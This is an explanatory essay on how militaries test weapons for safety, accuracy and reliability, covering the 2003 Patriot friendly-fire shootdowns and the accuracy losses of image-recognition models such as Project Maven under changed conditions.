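# Testing military systems for safety and accuracy, and what AI adds to the task

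## How weapons were tested before they contained learned components

Military test and evaluation establishes what a piece of equipment does, and how well, before troops have to depend on it. Testers fire or fly the equipment, freeze it, shake it, and have its intended users try it. Evaluators then compare the results with the contract's requirements and the users' needs. Verification establishes whether a system meets its written requirements, and validation establishes whether it does the job the military wanted it for. A radio that meets its whole specification, for example, may still be too heavy for the patrol that has to carry it. The usual abbreviation for the whole activity is TEVV (test and evaluation, verification and validation).

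For most of the history of weapons testing, a weapon's behaviour followed from its physical construction and from rules that engineers wrote. Some newer systems contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data or by trial and error. Militaries developed their test methods, and legislators wrote the laws behind them, for the older kind of system.

Most of the public record on weapons testing is American. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), an expert committee's study of the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), traces the Air Force's test organisation to 1951. The Air Force wanted to reduce aircraft accidents and establish common test practices for a fast-growing fleet. One wing of its Test Center, at Edwards Air Force Base, now flies more than 7,400 missions a year, including over 1,900 test missions.

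### Who tests, and for which decision

Developmental testing runs alongside design. Manufacturers test first, and then government engineers at the armed services' test centres check parts, software and finally the whole system against technical specifications and the contract. Designers use the results to correct faults, and officials use them when deciding whether a system is ready for production.

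In the early 1970s, for example, US Army shells filled with white phosphorus were becoming unstable in flight at high temperatures. Bill D'Amico, then an engineer at the Army's ballistics laboratory, described the investigation to Barton in *Testing Without Being a Tester* (2025). He ran laboratory experiments and worked out mathematically how resonance in the liquid filling interacted with the wobble of the spinning shell. His team then built instrumented fuses and fired shells on ranges in Virginia and Utah where an unstable flight would do no harm.

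Operational testing follows developmental testing. Ordinary crews operate and maintain equipment that matches what the factory will deliver, under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. Each US service has an operational test organisation independent of the programme developing the system. The Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024), a report by advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, equates developmental testing with verification and operational testing with validation.

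The decision to buy a weapon in quantity depends on operational testing. Under the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, a major programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production until its initial operational testing is complete. The U.S. Code defines low-rate production as the smallest quantity that will supply items for those tests, set up a production base and allow an orderly increase in output.

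Live-fire testing examines the damage a system takes or inflicts. If a vehicle or aircraft protects its crew, testers load it with its normal fuel and explosives and shoot at it with the munitions it would probably meet in combat. They look first at what would happen to the people inside. They fire munitions at realistic targets to see whether the targets are destroyed. A separate section of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires these tests for major systems before full production, early enough for designers to correct any problems found. The Secretary of Defense can waive the tests by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must then explain how the department will evaluate the system instead.

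According to the National Academies, the Air Force has traditionally tested aircraft in separate developmental and operational phases. An aircraft that passes operational testing can be fielded, while one that fails goes back to the developmental testers, who re-examine its technical performance. This arrangement assumes that a design becomes stable, after which the same evidence can support many years of use.

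### How engineers assess safety

The American standard for safety work is MIL-STD-882. Its fifth revision, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), defines safety as the absence of conditions that could kill, injure or sicken people, damage property or harm the environment. A mishap is an unintended event that causes such harm, and a hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap.

Engineers start by listing every hazard they can find in the hardware, the software, the points where people interact with the machine, and the intended use and surroundings. They also draw on accident records from similar systems. They enter each hazard in a tracking log, along with the mishaps it could cause, the estimated risk, the chosen remedy, proof that the remedy works, and the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk.

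To rate a hazard, engineers combine the severity of the worst mishap with its probability. "Catastrophic" covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million; "negligible" covers minor injury without a lost working day, minimal environmental damage or a loss below $100,000. Probability runs from "frequent" down to "improbable". The two ratings meet in a matrix:

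| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose a stray current could ignite a rocket while a crew is loading it. Someone could die, so the severity is catastrophic. If the engineers judge the event unlikely but possible within the life of one launcher, its probability is remote and the risk is Serious. The standard ranks the remedies from best to worst: a design without the dangerous circuit, a design change that reduces the risk, an engineered safeguard such as an interlock, a warning device, and finally signs, training and protective gear. An interlock might lower the probability to improbable and the risk to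 Medium. The risk from a potentially fatal hazard can fall below Medium only if the design removes the hazard. Before anyone works near the launcher, an official of the right rank must accept the remaining risk, and a representative of the users must formally agree if that risk is Serious or High.

"Improbable" generally means less than one chance in a million. A committee borrowed that number from munitions work because it seemed unapproachable, according to a briefing on the standard's history from NDIA, the US defence industry association.

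The method assesses known hazards thoroughly but does not rate any that nobody has listed, although the standard requires staff to revise the ratings when accidents or user reports reveal new hazards. For software, engineers classify each function by how much control it has over the system and set the depth of analysis and testing accordingly. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page for acquisition staff, the assessment must now also cover hazards from autonomy and artificial intelligence.

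### How testers measure accuracy

The usual measure of a munition's accuracy is circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the rounds land. If the misses follow a bell curve centred on the aim point, with the same standard deviation σ in both directions, the share of rounds landing within a distance *r* is 1 − exp(−*r*²/2σ²). Setting that share to one half gives a CEP of σ√(2 ln 2), or about 1.18σ. With a CEP of 10 metres, half the rounds land within 10 metres and about 94 per cent within 20. The remaining one in sixteen lands farther out and could hit a school 25 metres from the aim point.

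A single radius also does not show the shape of the scatter. Artillery shells can miss long or short by much more than they miss left or right. D'Amico's group at the Army's research laboratory demonstrated a fuse, with one accelerometer and one magnetic sensor, that reduced the large range errors and made the pattern nearly circular.

Testers need two numbers to describe a sensor's accuracy. The detection rate is the share of real targets it reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects it reports as targets (for a radar, often the number of false reports per hour). An engineer can nearly always improve one rate by moving the sensor's alarm threshold, but doing so worsens the other, so neither number means much alone.

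Even together, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate can mislead about use in the field. A sensor might detect 95 per cent of enemy vehicles and give a false alarm on 1 per cent of other vehicles. On a test range with 500 of each, it would report 475 real targets and 5 false ones. On a road with 10 enemy vehicles among 1,000, it would report nine or ten real targets and about ten false ones, so half its alarms would be wrong. Both rates are the same in the two settings, but enemy vehicles make up a much smaller share of the traffic on the road.

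### How far "safety and accuracy" describes the older tests

People who argue for new ways of testing AI sometimes describe the old ways as checks on safety and accuracy, which is a fair shorthand for developmental testing. The National Academies write that, at the basic level, Air Force developmental testing centres on safety of flight, while operational testing focuses on tactics and operating concepts. But during developmental testing, engineers also test a system against the performance figures in its contract, which may have little to do with safety or accuracy.

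In the *Department of Defense Authorization Act, 1984* (1983), the US Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational testing as field testing under "realistic combat conditions" to determine how effective and suitable a weapon is when typical military users take it into combat. Effectiveness is whether a unit can accomplish its mission with the equipment, and suitability is whether the unit can keep the equipment working and supplied with the people and training it actually has.

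Congress passed the law to get candid reporting as much as better test methods. In *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation*, its evidence in support of a bill to create the post, Congress's audit office (GAO) warned that decision-makers were not giving test results adequate weight, under pressure from urgency, long lead times and special interests. GAO also found that the data sheets Congress relied on left out test results and known weaknesses. The Director therefore answers to neither the developers nor the buyers. The President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent, the Director may take views straight to the Secretary of Defense, and the law bars the Director from running developmental tests. The Pentagon has since cut back the office, which is known as DOT&E.

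The 1983 act created the office. According to the legislative notes in the U.S. Code, the explicit bar on full production before operational testing came in a law of October 1986, which also introduced the live-fire requirement. Later rules blocked some easy ways to avoid a realistic test. According to the summary of the current text in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4171*, contractor employees who worked on a system may not run its operational tests, and a study based only on simulation or documents does not count as an operational test.

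D'Amico's artillery work shows why effectiveness should be tested separately from accuracy. His laboratory had made indirect fire more accurate, but found that it was still not very effective. The largest errors came from not knowing exactly where the target was. Gunners also seldom had anyone watching the target, so they fired at it again without knowing whether they had already destroyed it. A range test with a surveyed target would have shown the improved accuracy but neither of these problems. The laboratory's finding was one reason for the Army's interest in small drones that a gun or tube could launch over the target area.

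DOT&E's *Realistic Operational Conditions Guidance 3.0* lists what a realistic test requires: typical operators and maintainers, production-representative equipment, adequate stand-ins for the enemy's weapons, and a mission run from end to end. It also calls for evaluation against a baseline, meaning the system or team that the new one would replace, but only "when appropriate". Similarly, a 2017 provision from Congress allows the services to report how a new system performed relative to the old one if the data exist without further testing, but does not require it.

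The older testing regime covered the operational environment well on paper, but it was weaker on timing. Planners set requirements early, based on their best forecast of the enemy, and the final operational assessment may come years later. The Defense Science Board lists adversaries' advances during that interval among the main difficulties of the present system for major acquisitions in general, with or without AI.

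### What a run of successes proves

However realistic the test, it has a limited number of trials, and a standard piece of arithmetic fixes how much they can prove. Suppose that a missile works with probability *R* each time. The chance that it works in *n* independent trials running is *R*ⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least *R* with 95 per cent confidence, testers need a run of successes so long that a missile of exactly that reliability would achieve it no more than one time in twenty:

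*R*ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *R*.

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon is at least 95 per cent reliable takes 59 trials without a failure. Showing 99 per cent reliability takes 299, and 99.9 per cent takes about 2,995. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free trials needed is three divided by the failure rate to be ruled out. A plan that allows one failure needs 93 trials to show 95 per cent reliability.

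Few programmes can afford 299 firings of an expensive missile, let alone 2,995. To show by trials alone that the chance of a mishap is below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without one. Engineers instead reach such figures by reasoning from the design, testing components separately and using physics to connect the results. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, gives the example of an aircraft's flight envelope. The envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads that the aircraft can safely combine. Because engineers understand aerodynamics, pilots can test points near the edges of the envelope and infer that the aircraft is safe between them.

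The arithmetic is valid only if the design stays fixed, the trials are independent, and the trial conditions represent conditions in actual use.

Changing the design partway through testing divides the trials between two versions. If engineers alter the missile's guidance after the fortieth of 59 successes, the new version has only 19 successes, which support a reliability of about 85 per cent. Engineers may argue that the old trials still count because the change was small, but the argument then depends on their understanding of the change. Trials also provide less evidence when they are not independent, though this is harder to notice. Fifty-nine consecutive video frames from one drone flight, showing the same truck in the same light, are closer to one trial than to 59.

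Testing in unrepresentative conditions is the most serious problem, because more testing in the same conditions does not correct it. For example, a system might never fail in the desert, where all its trials take place, but fail half the time in snow, where it will carry out a fifth of its missions. Its true reliability across all missions would be 90 per cent. Fifty-nine desert trials would appear to support a reliability of 95 per cent, and 2,995 would appear to support 99.9 per cent, so the extra trials would make the testers more confident in a wrong estimate.

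### What changes when behaviour comes from data

None of these assumptions held perfectly for older weapons. Conventional software changed too, and no test range ever fully reproduced a war. But testers knew why a system behaved as it did, and they used that knowledge to infer how it would behave in conditions the trials had not covered.

In a programmed system, a person writes the rules. If a controller is meant to open a valve when the pressure passes a set value, a tester can read the rule, try pressures on either side of that value and be fairly sure how the controller will behave at other pressures. Developers of a learned component instead collect examples, such as images labelled "tank" or "no tank", and a training procedure adjusts thousands or billions of numerical weights until the outputs match the labels. The resulting rule exists only as those weights, so a tester has no written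 rule to read. The learned rule may depend on features that happened to accompany the right answer in the training data.

Porter and colleagues illustrate the danger with a self-driving car. In many places the ground rises at the edge of a road, because of a kerb or a bank. A car trained and tested there could learn to identify road edges by this rise, and it would appear to detect them perfectly until it reached a cliff, where it would find no rise and drive over. They also compare a pressure-activated landmine with a sentry robot that shoots at anyone who comes too close. The two perform much the same task, but testers worry less about the landmine because everyone knows what sets it off and that it cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. Commanders can plan around a known defect. With the robot, testers first have to discover which information it uses to decide whether to shoot.

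The flight-envelope method depends on inferring how a system will behave between test points. Aerodynamicists can do this for a wing because they know that airspeed and altitude govern its behavior. The inference is weaker for a learned classifier, because testers may carefully vary range and lighting when its output actually depends on the texture of the background.

Small changes to the input can matter too. A basic image classifier might multiply the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight and add up the products to get a score. Suppose the weights all have the same size, *w*, but some are positive and some negative, and every pixel changes by 1 per cent of the brightness scale. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about *w*. If each change pushes the score in the same direction, it moves by 100*w*, perhaps enough to turn "tank" into "no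 tank", though a person would see almost the same picture. Testing with random noise will therefore make the classifier look much more robust than it is against an opponent who chooses the changes.

The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), another chapter of the Air Force study, notes that most current models are trained and tested before deployment and do not learn by themselves afterwards. A neural network, the most common kind of learned model, is predictable in the narrow sense that the same input produces the same output. Its output varies because noisy sensors, bad weather and missing data corrupt the input. The committee found these models distinctive because nobody has a good theory of how they respond to such corruption, and because they often fail abruptly and in ways that people do not expect.

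When developers retrain a model, the first assumption of the reliability arithmetic no longer holds. A programmer who edits one rule can often show which functions the change affects, but retraining can shift all the weights at once. A model that has learned to recognise a new vehicle may therefore have become worse at recognising an old one. The retrained model is a new article for testing purposes, so testers have to repeat the earlier trials, a practice called regression testing, and cannot simply add the new results to the old.

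Testers also need a standard to test against. For traditional hardware, the National Academies explain, they measure well-defined and largely static performance parameters that officials settle during design. No one can specify as completely what a tank looks like from every angle, under every camouflage net, or half hidden by every kind of tree. In practice, a labelled dataset takes the place of the specification, and accuracy means agreement with that dataset. The National Academies committee called choosing requirements a persistent challenge, both for a model alone and for the system that contains it. A later Pentagon manual on testing AI also discusses this difficulty.

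A dataset can leave out many real conditions, such as desert or snow. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. A new season, a replacement camera or an enemy painting its vehicles differently can cause it. The National Academies consider it certain that deployed models will encounter conditions missing from their training data. They conclude that the Air Force's established test process, which sharply separates developmental and operational phases, fails for AI.

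The Defense Science Board is less sweeping. It judges present test methods generally adequate for software that recognises major military vehicles, because the vehicles and sensors change slowly, training data exist for different environments, and testers can measure correct identifications and false positives. It sees more trouble where an opponent adapts within days, as the makers of roadside bombs did, and most where a jamming system has to adapt faster than a person can react. The two bodies disagree less than they seem to, because the older calculations still work in the Board's favourable case, where trial conditions represent use and the design stays unchanged for a while.

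For a learned component, much depends on stating the range of conditions in which the test evidence supports its use. Testers call this range the *operating envelope*. Engineers can calculate the limits of an aircraft's envelope before the first flight and confirm them with a few careful sorties. No equation gives the limits for an image classifier, so testers have to check, one condition at a time, whether evidence from summer still holds in winter or evidence from one camera holds for the next. Until they have done so, they can claim only an envelope that covers roughly the conditions in the test set.

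## The Patriot air-defence system in Iraq, 2003: a tested system in an untested setting

A weapon can operate outside its operating envelope even if no part of it uses machine learning. During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, US Army crews using Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot could run most of an engagement automatically, but it followed rules written by engineers and had learned nothing from data. The incidents therefore help to separate the testing problems that predate AI from those that AI adds.

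A Patriot battery has a radar, a control van and up to eight launchers, and several batteries answer to a battalion headquarters. An operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. The batteries' job in Iraq was to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

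Patriot did well at its main job of stopping ballistic missiles. A Defense Science Board task force (2005) found that batteries had engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended. It counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

### How a Tornado came to look like a missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. A British board of inquiry reconstructed the events in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

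Patriot's computer classified each object by comparing its flight profile and other characteristics with stored criteria. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because engineers had based them on the many types available worldwide. A Tornado descending towards its base met these criteria, and the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

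The next check was identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radar transmits a coded question and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies. The battery sent its question in Mode 4, which is encrypted, and got no reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not display. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft replied to any IFF question during the mission. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. Patriot's criteria treated the lack of a reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile.

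Problems with identification friend or foe (IFF) extended well beyond one aircraft. A Defense Science Board task force reported that Mode 4, the encrypted military IFF mode, performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The task force was puzzled that the military had never had the resolve to fix it.

A crew with a wider view of the air traffic might still have recognised a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working. This battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence board thought that the missing links might also explain why the battery had trouble getting its Mode 1 codes. If so, two apparently separate safeguards failed for the same reason, and multiplying their individual failure rates would have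 given far too low an estimate of the chance that both would fail.

That left the crew's own judgement. According to the British account, they had about a minute to decide. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied the incidents for the Army, puts the time at under ten seconds. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats but included little on Iraq's weapons or on spotting false alarms. The board judged that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US investigators found that the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to the Pentagon's news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

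### The loss of the F/A-18

Pilots knew about the danger. UPI (2003) reported that the US Navy pilot Nathan White named American Patriots among his main concerns in his last e-mail home. Two days after the Tornado was lost, a US F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired at it, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April a Patriot shot down White's F/A-18 near Karbala, killing him.

After the Tornado incident, commanders had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but they could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution failed. Radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in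 automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so this was in effect an order to fire. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and locked on to the F/A-18.

Two batteries had misidentified the jet as an incoming missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains in *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could generate false missile tracks, or "ghost tracks". If that happened here, the second report did not independently confirm the first.

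### Rare errors among very many friendly aircraft

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board called this a ratio of 4,000 to 1, though the two figures give nearly 4,600 to 1. It wrote that with about 60 Patriot units deployed, the possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. If each of the 60 units observed every flight once, there would be about 2.5 million observations, which supports that order of magnitude. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists 54 batteries, which would give 2.2 million. Both estimates are rough, because no battery's radar could cover the whole theatre and a single flight could pass the same battery more than once.

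With so many observations, even a tiny error rate produces accidents. Take an invented system that mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 500,000 observations. Over a million friendly observations, the expected number of mistakes is

1,000,000 × 1/500,000 = 2.

If the observations are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − e⁻², or about 86 per cent. On a test range where friendly aircraft made 1,000 passes, testers would have a 99.8 per cent chance of seeing no mistake. To rule out an error rate this high with 95 per cent confidence, they would need about 1.5 million passes without a mistake.

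The table shows the same invented system in different settings. It assumes that the system engages every enemy missile and fires at every friendly aircraft it misclassifies.

| Invented setting | Friendly observations | Enemy missiles | Expected shots at friendly aircraft | Share of engagements against friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test range | 1,000 | 20 | 0.002 | 0.01% |
| Massed missile attack | 10,000 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.004% |
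| Crowded friendly sky | 1,000,000 | 9 | 2 | 18% |

The software is the same in all three rows. In the last row, nearly one in five engagements is against a friendly aircraft because there are so few enemy missiles. US Patriot units in Iraq had the same proportion, two of eleven engagements. The proportions match because the assumed error rate produces two mistakes, so that rate is not an estimate of Patriot's real error rate.

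The vehicle sensor on the road also faced few real threats, so half its alarms were wrong. This is known as the base-rate argument. The task force applied it to Patriot's design and found that largely automatic operation and crews who trusted the software would suit a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for Iraq.

An average error rate can also make an accident look more like bad luck than it was. The risk across the 41,000 sorties was concentrated in flights like the Tornado's, with a silent transponder and a descent that fitted the missile criteria. Testers who knew those criteria could have flown a few aircraft with their transponders off down a normal approach to an airfield beside a battery. They would probably have seen the misclassification quickly, without needing a million random passes.

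### What the tests had covered

Patriot's newest version, PAC-3, had been through initial operational testing, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, judged it effective against "a limited set of threats". In its 2004 review of the programme, *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, the office also reported that testers could examine only one battery at a time because only one simulator of the necessary kind had been available. Testing a single battery cannot reveal ghost tracks created by neighbouring radars, or a battalion officer's order causing a launch from a battery whose mode the officer has forgotten.

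DOT&E called for one or two more simulators and for tests during joint and coalition exercises with many types of aircraft. A year later, in *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, it specified that the simulated targets should be of representative types and numbers, "including friendly aircraft". In 2004, DOT&E cautioned that it still lacked the data to fully evaluate Patriot's performance in combat.

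*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, reports that operational tests before the war had already shown that Patriot's automated logic could misclassify tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and the Army did not teach crews about it. Everyone assumed that operators would compensate for the machine's mistakes, but no test checked whether they could.

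Engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-ballistic-missile system built to meet a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly and civilian aircraft. Hawley recalls that when the Army fielded it in 1984, official guidance was not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because engagements with Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles moved too fast for manual control. He thinks the Army came out of that war overconfident in the automation, and it then reduced both the experience and the training of its crews. Hawley had warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has a stake in this account. But the British board and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had taught its crews to trust the system.

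### Why the crew belongs in the test

Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on an automated system. People who have it monitor the machine less carefully and accept its recommendations without looking for contrary evidence. They are more prone to it when the machine has been right for a long time and when their job is mainly to watch. The general who asked for the Army's study described that job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

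Automation bias affects how safe the whole system is. In the invented example, the two expected shootdowns fall to 0.2 if crews recognise nine out of ten false tracks in time, but stay at two if crews accept every classification. Hawley calls an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". Testers can estimate the crew's contribution by inserting false tracks into simulated battles without warning the crew. They also have to count the real missiles that get through while a crew hesitates. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its specific permission for every shot, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from the war.

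The Army had a chance to measure all this when it tested Post-Deployment Build 6, a software release meant to correct many of the faults exposed in Iraq. Hawley's team, which took part as human-factors evaluators, found that testers still concentrated on hardware and software and treated the soldiers' performance as a secondary matter that questionnaires could cover. The test unit had not reached its training goals, and planners rewrote events to match what the crews could manage. When crews are poorly prepared, a bad result may reflect the system, the training or both, and an easier script hides the problem. Even so, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, occurred too often during the test. Similar errors were still appearing in tests of later upgrades when Hawley wrote again in 2017, particularly when events departed from the script.

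The 2011 *Armed Forces Journal* article *Not by widgets alone* concludes that testers should test the system together with its crew, inside the organisation that will use it. The article also describes a design change called Weapon Safe, which prevents Patriot from engaging a tracked object until an operator explicitly consents. The change created new training needs because crews have to know when to refuse consent.

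### Would proper operational testing have been enough?

The Patriot case gives considerable support to sceptics of special test regimes for AI. A conventional system failed because testers had not tested it with realistic numbers of friendly aircraft, its real communications and typical crews. The legal definition of operational testing already called for such conditions. Sceptics can therefore argue that this testing needs to be done properly but does not need a wider scope.

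Other accidents show the same problem. Ding describes one from 1991, when a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, because a timing error in the software had grown during long continuous operation. Specialists knew of the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they doubted crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding argues that such cases should be the foundation for understanding the risks of military AI, though he also expects AI to bring new risks. A more recent accident occurred in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025).

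The Patriot case supports the sceptics on the scope of testing, because operational tests were already supposed to cover every condition that mattered in 2003. It gives less reason to think a better final test would have solved the problem, since earlier tests had found the misclassification and the Army still went to war without correcting it. Ding blames a development process in which users first try a system when its design is nearly complete and changes have become too expensive. Hawley adds that the Army's evaluators could require a programme manager to produce a plan for correcting faulty equipment, but had no such power over the commands responsible for training.

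The case also cannot settle what a learned component would add, because Patriot had none. Its classification criteria were written down, so after the Tornado was lost, investigators could establish that the aircraft had met them, explain why they were so broad and recommend narrower ones. If a neural network had classified the Tornado as a missile, investigators would have had to run experiments to find out which features of its flight had led to that classification and which other aircraft shared them.

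## Image recognition that loses accuracy in new conditions: an Air Force experiment and Project Maven

Unlike Patriot, an image-recognition model has no written criteria that investigators can read after a mistake. It may work well until the camera, the season or the country changes. Two American cases give an idea of how much accuracy it can lose: an Air Force experiment that a general described in 2021, and Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known programme for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery.

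### A missile detector that was confidently wrong

Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described the experiment in remarks that Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021). Engineers first tried a target-recognition program on one surface-to-surface missile, which a sensor viewed from an oblique angle, and it performed well. They then gave it data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and it was correct about 25 per cent of the time.

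The 90 per cent in the headline was the program's own estimate of how often it was right, not its accuracy before the change. It made that estimate when about three in four of its answers were wrong. "It was confidently wrong," said Simpson, who blamed the training data. He gave no accuracy figure for the first set of conditions and no count of images, so it is unknown how far accuracy fell. The cause is also uncertain, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together.

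### Why the confidence stayed high

A typical classifier computes a score *z* for each label it knows and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

confidence in label *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

With only two labels, "missile" and "no missile", the model's confidence depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 2.2 gives 90 per cent. Suppose the model has learned to associate a long bright edge on pale ground with the label "missile". Seen from overhead, a pipe or a parked trailer may have a similar edge and produce the same gap. The formula has no term for how unfamiliar the picture is, and the percentages must add up to 100 even when neither label fits. Training widens the gap on correctly labelled examples, but it cannot teach the model to give lower confidence for pictures from a sensor that was not in the training data.

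Engineers call a model calibrated if the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. They can calibrate a model by rescaling its confidence scores on a set of test images, but the calibration then holds only for conditions like those in the set. In Simpson's test, hiding every detection below 80 per cent confidence would probably have removed few of the errors.

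### What an image model relies on

*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, describes many shifts between conditions as changes of style, in which texture, colour, lighting and sensor characteristics change but the object stays the same. People mostly ignore such changes, but a model may have learned to depend on the style of its training images. The background is a particular problem because a vehicle usually fills only a small part of the picture.

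Some training methods are meant to reduce this dependence. One splits each picture mathematically into its phase, which carries the structure of the scene, and its amplitude, which is closer to its style. Developers then mix the amplitudes of different pictures and leave the phase unchanged, so the model trains on the same shapes in many styles. Such methods help, but Hofmeijer and colleagues report that even large models trained on very broad data lose performance on unfamiliar images, especially in specialised fields such as the military, where pictures are scarce.

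A common way of testing can miss this loss of accuracy. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), developers typically set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their data for testing, and they should check that the portions are statistically similar. A test on the reserved portion therefore measures how well the model handles new pictures from the same conditions. If all the data came from a desert, the test doesn't measure how the model performs in snow or jungle. To find that out, testers need images from a place, season or sensor that the developers left out of training altogether.

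### Project Maven in the desert, the jungle and the snow

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The name now covers several things. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Washington research centre CSIS, separates Maven's target-recognition models from the Maven Smart System, a map-based platform that displays their detections alongside other intelligence. The accuracy figures discussed here are for the recognition models. The platform also uses language models, which need different tests.

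Much of the public evidence comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on Maven in 2026. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, notes that the project has been exempt from public-records requests for years and that its budget is classified. Manson's numbers therefore rest largely on interviews, and outsiders cannot check them against test reports.

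Maven's first models were deployed to Somalia in 2017, where they labelled clouds as flying school buses. The next year, in Afghanistan, they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book. Kraus writes that more than half of the early detections were wrong, although during one raid a model detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

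The models improved in dry terrain but later failed elsewhere. *Point, click, destroy* gives success rates of 70 per cent in Afghanistan and 30 per cent in the Philippines. Manson described the later failures in an interview with The Wire China.

| Where | Reported score | What differed from the earlier data |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 70% | Little: dusty yellow ground |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | Green jungle and different objects |
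| Ukraine, at first | 10–30% | Snow, Russian tanks, wrecked tanks |
| Ukraine, after retraining | Higher, no figure given | New satellite images in the training data |

Snow and battle damage caused different problems for the models in Ukraine. Snow changes the background and can cover part of a vehicle, but the correct label is still "tank". When an explosion has blown off the turret, that label is no longer enough, because a commander wants to know that the tank is already destroyed. The models could not tell intact tanks from wrecked ones, so analysts could not use them to assess battle damage.

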